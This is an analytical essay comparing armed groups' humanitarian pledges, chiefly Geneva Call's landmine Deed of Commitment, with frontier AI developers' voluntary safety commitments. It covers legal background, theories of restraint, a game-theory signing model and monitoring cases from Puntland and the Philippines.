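# Voluntary Restraint Outside Formal Regimes: Armed Groups' Humanitarian Pledges and AI Developers' Safety Commitments

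## Promises made outside treaties and statutes

Most armed conflicts today take place inside a single state and involve at least one armed group, an organised force outside any state's army that fights a government or another such force. Only states can join the treaties that govern war, but many armed groups have publicly promised to give up landmines, keep children out of the fighting or spare civilians. Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have made related promises, such as to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A pledge is a public promise of restraint that no treaty or statute required. AI companies usually call theirs commitments.

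Promises made outside treaties and statutes may be empty. For armed groups, that possibility can be weighed against more than two decades of signatures, inspections and studies, but the main AI commitments date only from 2023. Whether the armed groups' record can help in judging AI developers' commitments depends partly on what the groups promised, to whom, and how much of it the law already required.

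### What the law requires of armed groups

International humanitarian law, or the law of war, limits how parties fight and protects people who are not fighting. Its treaties dealt mainly with wars between states until 1949, when governments put the same article on internal conflicts into all four Geneva Conventions. This article, known as Common Article 3, binds "each Party to the conflict", including rebels. The parties must treat humanely anyone who is not fighting, or who has stopped because of wounds, capture or surrender. The article forbids murder, torture, hostage-taking, humiliating treatment and executions without a proper trial, and requires the parties to care for the wounded.

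Riots and banditry fall below the threshold. Mack (2008) explains in *Increasing Respect for International Humanitarian Law in Non-International Armed Conflicts*, a guide for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), that the violence must reach a certain intensity and the group must have some structure and a chain of command. A second treaty, Additional Protocol II of 1977, adds bans on rape, starvation as a method of combat and collective punishment. It applies only where the state has ratified it and the group holds enough territory to sustain operations against the state's forces. Customary law fills many of the gaps. It grows out of what states generally do and accept as law, and it covers every party to a conflict, whatever that party has signed. Bongard and Somer (2011) report in *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* that a 2005 ICRC study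 identified at least 140 customary rules that govern armed groups.

Lawyers agree that international humanitarian law binds armed groups but disagree about why. *The applicability of international humanitarian law to organized armed groups* (Kleffner, 2011) examines five explanations. The first is that a government that accepts a rule accepts it for everyone under its authority, including those in revolt. The others rely on the duties of individual fighters, the government-like functions that some groups perform, the limited legal personality of the groups themselves, or their consent. The first explanation gives both sides identical rules, but it implies that rebels must obey because their enemy signed. The National Liberation Front in Vietnam rejected that reasoning in the 1960s, when it declared that treaties others had agreed to did not bind it. Relying on consent would avoid this problem,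 but if consent were the only basis, a group could escape the law by withholding it. Kleffner does not choose among the five. The dispute matters in practice because an aid worker who cannot tell a commander why the rules apply to him has a weak case for compliance.

Armed groups also have almost no part in making the rules. They cannot ratify treaties, and their conduct in war does not help form customary law. Heffes and Somer (2020), in *Inviting non-state armed groups to the table*, found only one formal negotiation that included them alongside states, the 1974–1977 conference that drafted the Additional Protocols. Several national liberation movements, including the African National Congress and the Palestine Liberation Organisation, attended but had no vote. Heffes and Somer know of no process in which armed groups have shared in the final decision.

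An armed group "outside the regime" therefore has obligations under the law even though it is not a member. In practice, it has little reason to care about that law. Mack points out that a fighter who respects every rule can still face severe punishment at home simply for having fought. No one routinely checks compliance either, since neither Common Article 3 nor Additional Protocol II provides for monitoring.

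### Geneva Call and the landmine ban

Under the 1997 Ottawa Convention, or Mine Ban Treaty, member states renounce anti-personnel mines, which a person sets off by stepping on or near them. The convention does not apply directly to armed groups, though it obliges member states to punish anyone who breaks the ban on their territory. This gap was conspicuous because armed groups were at least as much a part of the problem as governments. Bongard and Somer report that between 1999 and 2009, monitors from the campaign to ban mines identified mine use by armed groups in at least 28 countries and allegations of use by 21 governments.

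Geneva Call (2002) told the treaty's members that some governments had stayed out because armed groups controlled mined land, while some armed groups refused to renounce mines because their government had not joined. A ban among states alone could not resolve this deadlock.

Members of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines set up Geneva Call, which came out of a conference on armed groups and mines in March 2000. According to the campaign's yearbook for that year, published by Human Rights Watch, its purpose was to promote humanitarian principles to armed groups and to hold them to the declarations they made. Geneva Call (2003) called the mine ban convention "a state mechanism" and saw no need to amend it. Armed groups would instead sign a parallel text, the Deed of Commitment. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army became its first signatory in 2001, according to the timeline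 in Geneva Call's *About us*.

Some governments disliked the idea of armed groups signing the deed. When the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) signed, Turkey objected that nobody had informed it or sought its consent, and called the signing "inappropriate and unacceptable", as Heffes and Somer record. These governments worried that a ceremony in Geneva would make a rebel army look like a government, a concern the deed's drafters had tried to address in the text.

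### The landmine deed, clause by clause

The version of the deed published by Geneva Call (2023) has a preamble and ten clauses. In the preamble, signatories accept that humanitarian law and human rights bind all parties to a conflict, and reject the idea that a just or revolutionary cause excuses inhumane methods.

Clause 1 bans mines, which it defines by their effect as any device that explodes because a person is present, comes close or touches it. The ban covers homemade tripwire bombs, which matters because many armed groups build their own devices. It also covers anti-vehicle mines that a person's weight can set off. Signatories may not use, make, acquire, keep or pass on such weapons "under any circumstances", and they must destroy their stocks. In clause 2, they also undertake to cooperate in clearing mines, warning civilians and helping victims.

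In Clause 3, signatories agree to supply information and reports and to let Geneva Call and its partner organisations monitor the ban, including by visiting any area where mines may be present. States have accepted less under the Ottawa Convention, which Bongard and Somer note has no mechanism for external monitoring. Both worked for Geneva Call, so their praise for the arrangement calls for some caution, but the text itself supports them on this point.

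Clause 4 requires the leadership to issue orders to its commanders and fighters, train them, and punish those who disobey. In clause 5, signatories treat the mine ban as one step towards respect for humanitarian norms in general, which gives Geneva Call a basis for raising other subjects later.

Clause 6 addresses the objections of governments such as Turkey's by stating that the deed does not affect the group's legal status. Its wording follows the disclaimer in Common Article 3. Under clause 7, signatories acknowledge that Geneva Call may publicise their compliance or non-compliance. The deed provides for no other penalty.

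Under the last three clauses, signatories will encourage other groups to join, the deed adds to or replaces any earlier declaration of theirs on mines, and it takes effect once they have signed it and the Canton of Geneva has received it. The ten clauses contain no expiry date, no withdrawal procedure, and no escape clause that would release the group under stated conditions, such as continued mine-laying by the government.

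The group's political and military leaders sign the Deed of Commitment, and Geneva Call countersigns as witness. The Canton of Geneva signs as custodian and keeps the document in its archives, but takes on no legal obligation. The ceremony usually takes place in the Alabama Room of Geneva's city hall, where states adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864. A group has to accept the whole text, since Geneva Call does not negotiate changes. Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* sets two further conditions. The group must have a chain of command that can carry orders to every level, and Geneva Call's staff must have direct and unimpeded access to the group's territory. If either condition is not met, the parties continue talks but do not sign.

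Those conditions are sensible, but they make it harder to measure what the deed achieves. A group that can control its fighters and tolerates visitors might behave better than others with or without a signature. Researchers call this pre-existing difference between signers and non-signers a selection effect. Geneva Call reported that by January 2019 it had dealt with over 120 armed groups and de facto authorities, of which more than 60 had signed at least one deed.

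Signing is followed by an implementation plan with deadlines and regular progress reports. Geneva Call looks into alleged violations and raises them confidentially with the group. If it confirms a violation, it presses the group's leaders to remedy it. It publicly exposes a group and breaks off dialogue only if the group persists in serious violations after every other approach has failed. Geneva Call says it has never had to do this.

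Puntland, a self-declared autonomous region of Somalia, shows how slowly a pledge can be carried out. Its president signed the deed in the Kenyan town of Eldoret in November 2002. According to the documents in the ICRC's *Geneva Call, Puntland State of Somalia Adhering to a Total Ban*, the authorities disclosed 48 stockpiled mines to Geneva Call during a field visit in November 2004. They destroyed the mines in July 2008, after insecurity and a shortage of donors had delayed the work. A new president reaffirmed the pledge in 2009. The ICRC reprints the deed as a teaching case and leaves students to consider whether it creates an international obligation and, if so, towards whom.

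### Later deeds and other forms of promise

Geneva Call has since written four more deeds, on the protection of children (2010), sexual violence and gender discrimination (2012), health care (2018), and starvation and conflict-related food insecurity (2021). Its *Adoption of the Mine Ban Convention* (2017) put the number of signatories to the landmine deed at 49. Its *Thematic areas* lists a total of 70 groups and authorities across landmines, children, sexual violence and health care, and none for starvation.

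In law a deed is a unilateral declaration, in which one party states what it will do. Armed groups made such declarations long before Geneva Call existed. Algeria's National Liberation Front declared in 1956 that it would respect Common Article 3, and the National Liberation Army in Colombia listed rules it would follow in 1995 without citing any treaty. Mack collects these and many others. The group usually chooses the wording and scope of a one-off declaration and need not let anyone in to check compliance, whereas a deed has a fixed text, a witness, a custodian and a right of inspection.

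A code of conduct is a set of rules that leaders issue to their own fighters, often with punishments attached, and outsiders may never see it. Some groups write their own. In the mid-1990s the Sudan Allied Forces handed out a ten-point code after discussions with the ICRC. The different forms of commitment often build on each other. Mack treats a code as the natural next step after a declaration, and Geneva Call usually gets a group to review its code before the group signs a deed. In a special agreement, by contrast, both sides of a conflict commit themselves to the same rules. Special agreements are less common, partly because governments fear that signing one would lend the rebels legitimacy.

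Many of these promises repeat what the law already requires. The Algerian declaration of 1956 is one example, since Common Article 3 applied with or without it. Much of the health care deed also repeats existing law. The Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition's *Engaging Armed Non-State Actors in Protecting Health in Conflict* (2018) acknowledges that many of the Geneva Conventions' rules on hospitals and medical staff are customary law and already bind armed groups. The coalition argues for the deed because groups may not know or understand these rules. In the starvation deed, signatories refer to "our international legal obligations" towards civilians in areas they control (Geneva Call, 2023).

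The landmine deed goes further than the treaty rules for armed groups. Older rules that cover internal conflicts restrict mines but do not ban them, and the Ottawa Convention's ban applies only to states. Puntland renounced mines before Somalia had joined the convention. The children's deed is also stricter than Additional Protocol II, which forbids the recruitment of children under 15, whereas the deed sets the limit at 18. A later treaty on child soldiers also uses 18 for armed groups, but its wording is only that they "should not" recruit anyone younger. The 2012 deed covers rape, which was already unlawful, but also includes the wider aim of working towards ending gender discrimination.

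Consent to inspection is always a new commitment, even when the rule being inspected already applied. This is one answer to the complaint that a promise to obey existing law is empty. The opposite worry is that humanitarian organisations, by asking for promises, imply that the law binds only those who make them. Mack replies that a group's obligations stay the same whether it signs an incomplete declaration or refuses to sign any, and recommends that narrow declarations say so expressly.

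### The developers' counterpart

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, stand outside formal rules for a different reason. They can take part in law-making, including by lobbying legislators as other companies do, but few statutes dealt with the risks of their models when they made their first commitments. Some statutes now overlap with those commitments.

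In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test new systems before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks, to guard their unreleased models against theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the model's risks below limits set in advance.

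A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with making biological weapons, and which safeguards it will then apply. The leadership writes it for its own organisation, as with an armed group's code of conduct, and it is public, like a declaration. The developer keeps the text and can change it.

### Breach and revision

One way a pledge can fail is by breach, when the actor does not follow it but the text stays the same. Bongard and Somer report that by February 2012 Geneva Call had found conclusive evidence that one signatory of the landmine deed had violated the prohibition. The deed, which no signatory can edit, did not change.

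An actor revises a promise by rewriting or dropping its text. Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons. In February 2025 Google published a new version without the list. Something similar can happen in formal regimes. According to the United Nations' *Any weakening of the Ottawa Convention to ban landmines*, some states had withdrawn from the convention by December 2025, and suspensions of obligations had been announced, a step the convention does not provide for.

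To establish a breach of the landmine deed, someone has to reach the site of an explosion and work out who laid the device. Finding a revision only requires comparing two documents, provided somebody has kept the old one. But after a revision the actor may comply fully with what remains, so a count of breaches would miss Google's change.

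## Theories of why an actor limits itself

An armed group that signs the landmine deed gives up a weapon that its enemy may keep. The group is usually the weaker side, and the deed has no escape clause. Researchers have proposed several reasons why a group would accept such terms and keep to them, all with armed groups rather than companies in mind. The group may need the approval of people who care about humanitarian conduct, want other countries to recognise it as a state, expect its enemy to behave the same way, or believe that certain acts are wrong. Its leaders also need enough control over their fighters to keep the promise.

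These explanations often predict the same behavior, so one group's restraint seldom shows which of them is right. They differ on which groups will restrain themselves, which rules those groups will follow, and what would end their restraint.

### Approval and recognition

In *Compliant Rebels*, Jo divides rebel groups into those that seek legitimacy and those that are indifferent to it. A legitimacy-seeking group wants some audience, such as its own public or foreign states, to accept it as a political authority. If that audience cares about humanitarian conduct, the group has a reason to limit its violence. Jo argues that such groups are more likely to comply with international law.

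The thesis would be circular if good behaviour were the only evidence that a group sought legitimacy. Jo therefore looks for other signs: a political programme, close ties to a population at home, and foreign sponsors who care about human rights. Jo expects little restraint from groups that put military gains first, lack such ties or have sponsors with no interest in human rights.

Jo's leading example is the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN), which fought the government of El Salvador from 1981 to 1991. By Jo's account, it stayed on good terms with civilians and did not use child soldiers. In 1988 it published a defence of its methods that appealed to humanitarian norms. It signed a human rights agreement with the government in 1990 and later became a political party. A truth commission documented kidnappings and killings of government sympathisers by the FMLN, but attributed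 the vast majority of the war's abuses to the Salvadoran military. Jo contrasts the FMLN with the Revolutionary United Front in Sierra Leone, which massacred about 6,000 people in the capital in January 1999, and with the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, which abducted children to fill its ranks. Because these cases were picked for their contrast, they can illustrate Jo's theory, but testing it requires data on many groups.

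Seeking legitimacy should lead a group to restrain itself only where the people it depends on value restraint. Heffes, in *Beyond Compliance Symposium*, points out that a group can win favour with one community by putting that community's interests above another's, and break the law in doing so. A group's conduct should also worsen if it stops needing the people who value restraint, for instance because a new sponsor supplies money and weapons without conditions.

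Fazal (2017), in *Rebellion, War Aims & the Laws of War*, instead predicts a group's conduct from what it is fighting for. Secessionists, who want a new state, should be the least likely to attack civilians. Groups that want to take over the existing government should fall in the middle. Fazal expects the worst conduct from groups that fight mainly for plunder and from "religionist" groups, which want to replace the system of sovereign states with a religious order. A group can be religious without being religionist. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines, for example, has sought independence or autonomy at different times, but never the end of the state system.

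The prediction about secessionists follows from the way countries recognise one another. Most recognise states rather than governments, so rebels who capture the capital inherit their predecessors' recognition, however unsavoury they are. A breakaway state has no recognition to inherit, and other countries expect it at least to control a territory and a population, have a government and be able to conduct foreign relations. Some also ask for democracy and respect for human rights, and in practice it needs the support of the great powers as well. Secessionists therefore have more to lose from a reputation for atrocities. For example, Fazal notes that international opinion turned against the Chechen separatists after an attack on a Russian school in 2004.

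Secessionists also have a military reason for restraint, because the civilians they can most easily reach are their future citizens. The exception is people of another ethnicity who live on the land the secessionists claim. During Croatia's war of independence, secessionist fighters attacked Serb civilians, homes and churches, and Croatian officials publicly condemned the attacks.

Rebels who want to take over the government have conflicting incentives. Guerrillas rely on civilians for food and cover, but a weak group has few ways besides force to get their cooperation, and it constantly fears informers. Fazal expects such groups to be most brutal early on, when they are weakest. Groups funded by drugs or gems need civilians less and tend to attract recruits with few scruples.

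Some armed groups spare civilians for purely military reasons, which Fazal hesitates to call compliance with the law. The civilians are protected either way, but this restraint lasts only as long as the military interest does. The diplomatic incentive may not last either. Fazal concedes that other countries have not rewarded secessionists who obey the laws of war and have often let violators go unpunished, so secessionists who notice this have less reason to keep obeying.

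The two theories predict different conduct for the FMLN. It wanted to govern El Salvador rather than secede from it, so its war aim alone would predict middling conduct, while its political programme and local ties would predict the restraint that Jo describes. For a secessionist group with little local support and a brutal sponsor, the war aim would instead predict more restraint than the group's ties would.

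### Reciprocity

A group may also limit itself in the hope that its enemy will do the same. Prisoners are the clearest case, since each side often holds some of the other's fighters and can treat them well or badly in return. Reciprocity can also lead to abuse, because one side's atrocities give the other a motive and an excuse for its own. The Geneva Conventions rule out that excuse by requiring respect for their rules "in all circumstances".

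Fazal considers compliance with the laws of war largely reciprocal, but finds few civil wars in which a government's good conduct led rebels to behave well. Colombia is a partial example. Its government had accepted the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol II, and during peace talks between 1998 and 2002 the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) announced that its fighters would study and apply humanitarian law, though they did not always do so. In Eritrea's war of independence, the Eritrean People's Liberation Front gave surrendering Ethiopian soldiers fairly decent conditions even though Ethiopia generally mistreated the prisoners it took. Fazal sees this as a way for rebels to look better than the government, a motive closer to seeking legitimacy than to reciprocity.

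The two motives lead to opposite predictions about how an armed group will respond when the government attacks civilians. A group that restrains itself mainly in exchange for the government's restraint should soon abandon its pledge, while one that mainly wants to look better than the government has more reason to keep it.

### Conviction and control

Some groups refrain from an act because they think it is wrong. Heffes expects groups to comply with humanitarian law where it agrees with norms they already hold. The National Movement for the Liberation of Azawad, a Tuareg group in Mali, followed a traditional code of warfare called Achak, which forbids attacks on unarmed men, women, children and the elderly. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front set up a committee of Islamic scholars to compare humanitarian law with sharia, and they accepted most of the core rules with little trouble.

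The ICRC's *The Roots of Restraint* examines two state militaries and several types of armed group. It identifies socialisation, the process by which people come to accept norms and rules, as the key to restraint. Restraint that fighters have absorbed in this way should hold even when nobody is watching, which concern for reputation cannot guarantee.

But a group acting from conviction protects only the people it believes it should protect. It may sincerely want to keep children out of war and still recruit sixteen-year-olds, because its tradition treats them as adults. A group can also believe that it must use violence, as do the religionist groups Fazal describes. And conviction is hard to tell from strategy, since a group that wants approval will present its motives as moral.

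Even a sincere leader depends on other people to carry out the pledge. In *Internal Control*, Bangerter (2012) treats control over fighters as necessary for a group's survival. Insurgents work covertly and under attack, which weakens their hierarchy, yet the whole group can lose the support of the population or foreign backers over a single incident far down the ranks. Leaders therefore have reasons of their own to regulate what fighters do, and they use careful recruitment, oaths and initiation rituals, written rules, rewards and punishments.

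Strong control over fighters brings their conduct closer to what the leaders want, whether that is restraint or terror. Bangerter cites a description of the Lord's Resistance Army as a force that controlled its fighters tightly but left them great freedom in conducting campaigns of violence. Where control is weak, a sincere pledge can fail because fighters commit scattered abuses that no leader ordered. Some public promises never reach the fighters because they come from exiled politicians with no real authority over commanders in the field. Geneva Call responds to this problem by insisting that a group have a working chain of command before it signs.

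### The signing game

Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, in *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, put part of this reasoning into mathematical form. They used game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when a group would sign the landmine deed, when its government would join the Ottawa Convention, and whether either would then comply. The moves come in this order:

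1. The government decides whether to join the convention.
2. The group sees the government's choice and decides whether to sign the deed.
3. If only the group has signed, the government gets a second chance to join.
4. Each side that has signed decides whether to comply, without knowing what the other will do.

The government moves first because the convention existed before Geneva Call began collecting signatures.

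A side that gives up mines loses *w*, the military value of using them, and its enemy gains the same amount. A side that signs but keeps using mines avoids that loss and instead loses *c* for being caught. The government gains *r* in reputation if it joins first and nothing if it joins after the group. If the group signs and the government never does, the government loses 2*r*. The group's reputation does not change whether it signs or refuses.

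A signer complies only if being caught would hurt it more (*c*) than going without mines (*w*). Gleditsch and colleagues model two types of actor: a "nice" one, whose *c* is twice *w*, complies after signing, while a "mean" one, whose *c* is half of *w*, cheats. (The manuscript's main text swaps these definitions, but its appendix gives them correctly.) Each side knows its own type but can only estimate the other's.

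Solving such a game means working backwards from the last moves. In the first case, the government has already joined. If it complies, the group benefits from facing an army without mines whether or not it signs anything. Signing would only leave the group worse off, so it stays out.

Suppose instead that the group has signed and the government has not. A government of the complying type joins if the reputation it would lose by refusing, 2*r*, is greater than what it would lose militarily by joining, *w*. A cheating government is easier to persuade because it loses only *c* by joining.

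The group can foresee all this when it decides whether to sign. Its signature may shame the government into joining, and if the government then complies, the group gains the government's *w*. Provided that 2*r* is large enough to bring in a complying government, a group of the complying type signs if

chance that the government complies × government's *w* > group's *w*.

For a group that intends to cheat, the right-hand side is its *c* instead, since that is all a signature will cost it.

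### A worked example

Suppose giving up mines lowers the group's payoff by 4 and the government's by 5. Suppose also that *r* is 3 and that each side thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the other is the complying type.

The government at first waits to join. Joining at once would gain it 3 in reputation, but the group would then never sign. If the government waits and the group signs, the government can expect to gain 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from the group's restraint.

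The group then signs, because it can expect to gain 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from the government's restraint, more than the 4 it gives up. The government follows, because it would lose 6 in reputation by refusing and at most 5 by joining. A government that complies ends up worse off than if nobody had signed, since it gives up 5 and expects only 3.6 in return, but the group's signature has made refusing even worse.

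Now suppose the group sees the government hold back and puts the chance that the government would comply at only 0.7. The expected gain falls to 3.5, which is less than 4, so a complying group does not sign.

A weaker concern for reputation has a similar effect. If the chance is again 0.9 but *r* falls to 2, the government loses only 4 by refusing, so a government that would comply does not sign. A government that would cheat would still sign, because its *c* is 2.5, but it would keep its mines. The group would get nothing in return for signing, so neither side signs.

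The group considered so far would keep its word. A group with the same *w* of 4 but a *c* of only 2 would cheat after signing, so its calculation is different. The table shows what each group can expect to gain or lose by signing, compared with zero if it stays out.

| Government's chance of complying, and *r* | Complying group (pays 4) | Cheating group (pays 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, *r* = 3 | 4.5 − 4 = 0.5, signs | 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, signs |
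| 0.7, *r* = 3 | 3.5 − 4 = −0.5, stays out | 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, signs |
| 0.9, *r* = 2 | 0 − 4 = −4, stays out | 0 − 2 = −2, stays out |

The complying group signs only if the chance is above 0.8, while the cheat needs only 0.4. At 0.9 both groups sign, so a signature alone does not show who will comply. At 0.7 only the cheat signs, so growing distrust drives away the sincere signers first.

Inspections matter in this model because they raise *c*. If better monitoring raised the cheating group's *c* from 2 to 5, the group would comply after signing. But it would then lose 4 rather than 2 by signing, and at 0.7 it would no longer sign. Stricter monitoring can therefore make signatures more trustworthy but rarer.

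### Where the model is weak

In the game, a group's only reason to sign is to draw in its government. Gleditsch and colleagues assume that refusing does not harm a group's reputation, because such documents were too new for anyone to expect armed groups to sign them. A group can still damage its reputation by breaking a deed, and *c* includes that damage. But the assumption leaves out the motive at the centre of Jo's theory, and Gleditsch and colleagues themselves suggest, in discussing their results, that a deed offers groups a rare chance of international recognition. Even a small benefit of that kind would change the example, because a complying group that gained 1 in standing from signing would then sign at 0.7.

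The order in which groups and governments signed also fits the model poorly. In the model, a group signs only before its government does, and only if the government will follow. Gleditsch and colleagues count 41 groups that had signed by 2009. Three of them, two in Iraq and one in Sudan, signed first and their governments joined afterwards. Five, in Burundi, the Philippines and Turkey, signed after their government had joined, which the model rules out. The other 33 signed in countries whose governments had still not joined by 2009. More than half of those were in Somalia, which had no effective central government for most of that time, so the groups there lacked the opponent that the game requires. Some governments may have joined after 2009, but most of these groups evidently had another reason to sign.

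The model also allows only a side that has signed to give up its mines. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army, however, had already stopped using mines when it signed. FARC never signed a deed, despite years of approaches from Geneva Call, but began removing its mines in 2015 as part of a peace process.

One of the proofs also contains a mistake. In the appendix, when the group's estimate of the government starts at 0.7 and the other numbers match the main example, a cheating government would join at once and a complying one would hold back. Holding back would therefore show the group that the government is complying, and the group should sign. In the proof, however, the group infers the opposite and stays out. The mistake does not affect the main example, where both types of government hold back and the group learns nothing from it.

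Finally, each side in the game is a single decision-maker that chooses once whether to comply. The game therefore cannot represent a commander who ignores the leadership, or a group that abandons its pledge after the enemy breaks its own. Losses also change during a war. The complying group in the example keeps its word because it would lose 8 by being caught and loses only 4 by going without mines. If an army offensive raised the loss from going without mines to 10, the group would go back to laying them.

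## Monitoring records of the landmine pledge

In the signing game, everyone finds out when a group cheats, but in a real war someone has to hear of an explosion, reach the site, and work out what kind of device went off and who laid it. Geneva Call has tried to do this for the groups that signed its landmine deed, and Bongard and Somer describe what it had found by February 2012.

### Three checks

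The deed's monitoring clause does not specify the details, and Geneva Call developed three checks: the groups' own reports, information from third parties, and field missions.

At first, groups reported by letter, by email or in conversation. In 2004 Geneva Call introduced a standard form, modelled on the reports that states file under the Ottawa Convention. It covers possible violations, orders and punishments, the number and type of mines in stock, and progress in clearing mined land. Some groups sent detailed answers and others sent very little, and Geneva Call had trouble getting exact stockpile figures from several. A group that is hiding a violation is unlikely to report it on the form, but an inspector can check a declared stockpile figure by counting the mines.

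Most allegations come from third parties, such as mine-clearance organisations, national branches of the landmine campaign, journalists, governments and bodies that monitor ceasefires. Whether the deed bans a device depends on how it is set off, which local newspapers often leave out. Some third parties withhold information because sharing it could endanger an informant or cause an aid agency to lose access. In some countries, Geneva Call has trained local journalists to report explosions more accurately.

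Most field missions are routine visits to watch a group destroy mines, train its fighters or hold a workshop. If an allegation is serious and credible and third parties cannot settle it, Geneva Call can send a verification mission to question the group, interview victims and witnesses, and examine the site. Geneva Call needs no further consent for this because the group consented when it signed the pledge. Only pressing security reasons justify keeping inspectors out of an area. Geneva Call presents the findings to the group and then publishes them.

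### The figures to February 2012

By February 2012, 41 groups from ten countries and territories had signed the landmine deed. Nineteen were no longer active, because they had joined a state's authorities, dissolved or given up armed struggle.

Of the 41 signatories, 38 (93%) had reported on their own compliance, and the other three had dissolved soon after signing. Geneva Call had visited 29 signatories. Of the 12 it had not visited, seven had dissolved soon after signing, and governments had denied access to the other five. No signatory had ever turned a delegation away. At least nine groups had reported on themselves without a visit from Geneva Call, though its local partners met some of them.

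Together the signatories had destroyed more than 20,000 stockpiled anti-personnel mines and thousands of homemade bombs and pieces of abandoned ammunition. This is better evidence than a form, because a group that blows up its mines in front of outside experts has given something up. But a group that builds its own devices can replace what it destroys.

Geneva Call asked six signatories to explain allegations against them. All six replied, four after an internal investigation. Geneva Call also sent three verification missions, one to Puntland and two to the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) in the Philippines.

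### The treaty's unused procedure

The Ottawa Convention has no routine inspections. Under Article 8, a state that suspects another member of a violation can send it a request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General. If the requesting state gets no satisfactory answer within 28 days, a meeting of the members can consider the matter and vote by simple majority to send a fact-finding mission. The suspected state must admit the mission but may restrict its access to sensitive equipment, information and areas.

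By 2012 no state had formally invoked this procedure, despite serious and credible allegations against several members. Governments preferred informal consultations. Bongard and Somer cite Trevor Findlay, a specialist in arms-control verification, who explains that where nobody carries out routine inspections, any request for a special one looks like a hostile act.

| To February 2012 | Landmine deed | Ottawa Convention |
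|---|---|---|
| Reported on own compliance | 38 of 41 | 155 of 156 (first report) |
| Annual updates | no fixed schedule | 54–79% of members, depending on the year |
| Requests to explain an allegation | 6, all answered | none through the formal procedure |
| Verification missions | 3 | none |
| Deadline for destroying stocks | none | four years |

The comparison makes the deed look slightly better than it is. Geneva Call's six requests resemble the informal consultations that states also held, and the convention requires more detailed reports. The deed also sets no deadline for destroying mines, which makes delay harder to call a violation. Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearbook of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, states that Greece and Ukraine are violating the convention, because their deadlines passed in 2008 and 2010 and both still have stocks. Nobody could say the same of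 Puntland during the years it took to destroy its declared mines. The deed clearly had the stronger record on inspections, though, with three missions carried out under it and none under the convention.

### Puntland, 2007

In November 2006 the UN team monitoring the arms embargo on Somalia reported that Ethiopia had sent Puntland 180 anti-personnel mines and 340 mines of unspecified type. Puntland, which had signed the deed four years earlier, was preparing to fight the Islamic Courts Union, which controlled most of southern and central Somalia. This gave Puntland as strong a reason to break its pledge as it was ever likely to have.

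Puntland and Ethiopia denied the transfer. Geneva Call asked the UN team for its sources and the types of mine involved, but got no reply. Other organisations working in Somalia could neither confirm nor rule out the transfer, although some doubted other claims in the same UN report. Nobody reported that anti-personnel mines had been used in the fighting in late 2006.

Geneva Call's inspectors arrived in July 2007, eight months after the allegation. Insecurity had delayed them, as had a failed search for experts to destroy Puntland's 48 declared mines on the same trip. The commander of Puntland's forces denied acquiring new mines and gave the inspectors access to several of the military camps named in the UN report. In Galkayo they found 12 anti-vehicle mines and a large amount of dangerous old ammunition, including rockets and white phosphorus bombs, but nothing the deed banned. They found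 the 48 declared mines still in storage in Garowe. Geneva Call concluded that there was no evidence of a violation.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Anti-personnel mines are small, and eight months is plenty of time to move 180 of them. Bongard and Somer concede that it is very hard to verify an alleged transfer or to know whether a group has declared everything it has. They also report that the Mines Advisory Group (MAG), a British clearance organisation, and Puntland's mine action centre destroyed the 48 declared mines and then another 460 anti-personnel mines, but they do not explain where the additional mines came from. Puntland may have overlooked them, collected them elsewhere or acquired them later. Giving them up counts in its favour, but the stock it had declared was less than a tenth of what it eventually gave up.

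Ethiopia, a member of the Ottawa Convention, faced less scrutiny over the same alleged shipment. The presidents of two successive meetings of the convention's members also wrote to the UN team but received no answer, and no fact-finding mission went to Ethiopia.

### The Moro Islamic Liberation Front, 2002 and 2009

The MILF was one of the deed's first signatories, and allegations that it was using mines began almost immediately. Geneva Call sent a mission in April 2002. The Philippine government, citing security, refused to let the mission's foreign members, who included all its technical experts, visit the relevant sites. The team could still question the MILF's representatives.

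The MILF admitted that its fighters used homemade bombs set off by pulling a string, and said it believed the deed allowed them. The deed bans devices that a victim triggers, but not those that a fighter detonates on command. The MILF thought a hidden fighter pulling a string met that description. The mission disagreed because, in some arrangements, a passer-by could also catch the string with a foot. In its view, only an electronic trigger counted as detonation on command. The MILF agreed to stop using string-pulled devices.

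The MILF's violation seems to be the only conclusive one in Geneva Call's record, since Bongard and Somer refer readers to their Philippine case study for it and the later mission there ended without such a finding. It began as a disagreement over what the deed meant. The MILF's admission established the facts without any inspection of a bomb site. The admission may be a sign of the group's good faith, but it also means that Geneva Call had yet to prove a violation that a signatory denied.

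The second mission attempted that. In August 2008 the government and the MILF were about to sign an agreement on a central issue in their peace talks, but the signing fell through and fighting escalated. Over the next three months Philippine media carried reports, mostly from the army and police, of MILF landmines. Geneva Call obtained details from the government and put them to the MILF, which answered incident by incident. It denied involvement in some and said that in others it had used devices the deed permitted. Most residents had fled, so there were few independent witnesses.

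The MILF quickly and publicly accepted a verification mission. Geneva Call persuaded the government as well, arguing that an inspection would help the Philippines meet its own duties under the Ottawa Convention. But the government did not consider the area safe until both sides suspended military operations in July 2009. The team arrived in November, more than a year after the first allegations, and travelled with representatives of both sides' ceasefire committees. It had three questions to answer in order:

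1. Had anyone used anti-personnel mines in these incidents?
2. If so, was the MILF responsible?
3. If it was, did its commanders know, or should they have known?

The team found that anti-personnel mines had been used in two incidents and probably in a third. It could not determine who had laid them because several armed forces had been active in the same places. It thought that fighters associated with the MILF were likely to have been involved in one incident, but it lacked the proof it wanted. It therefore could not answer the question about commanders, so it could not tell whether the MILF had broken its promise or had weak control over fighters.

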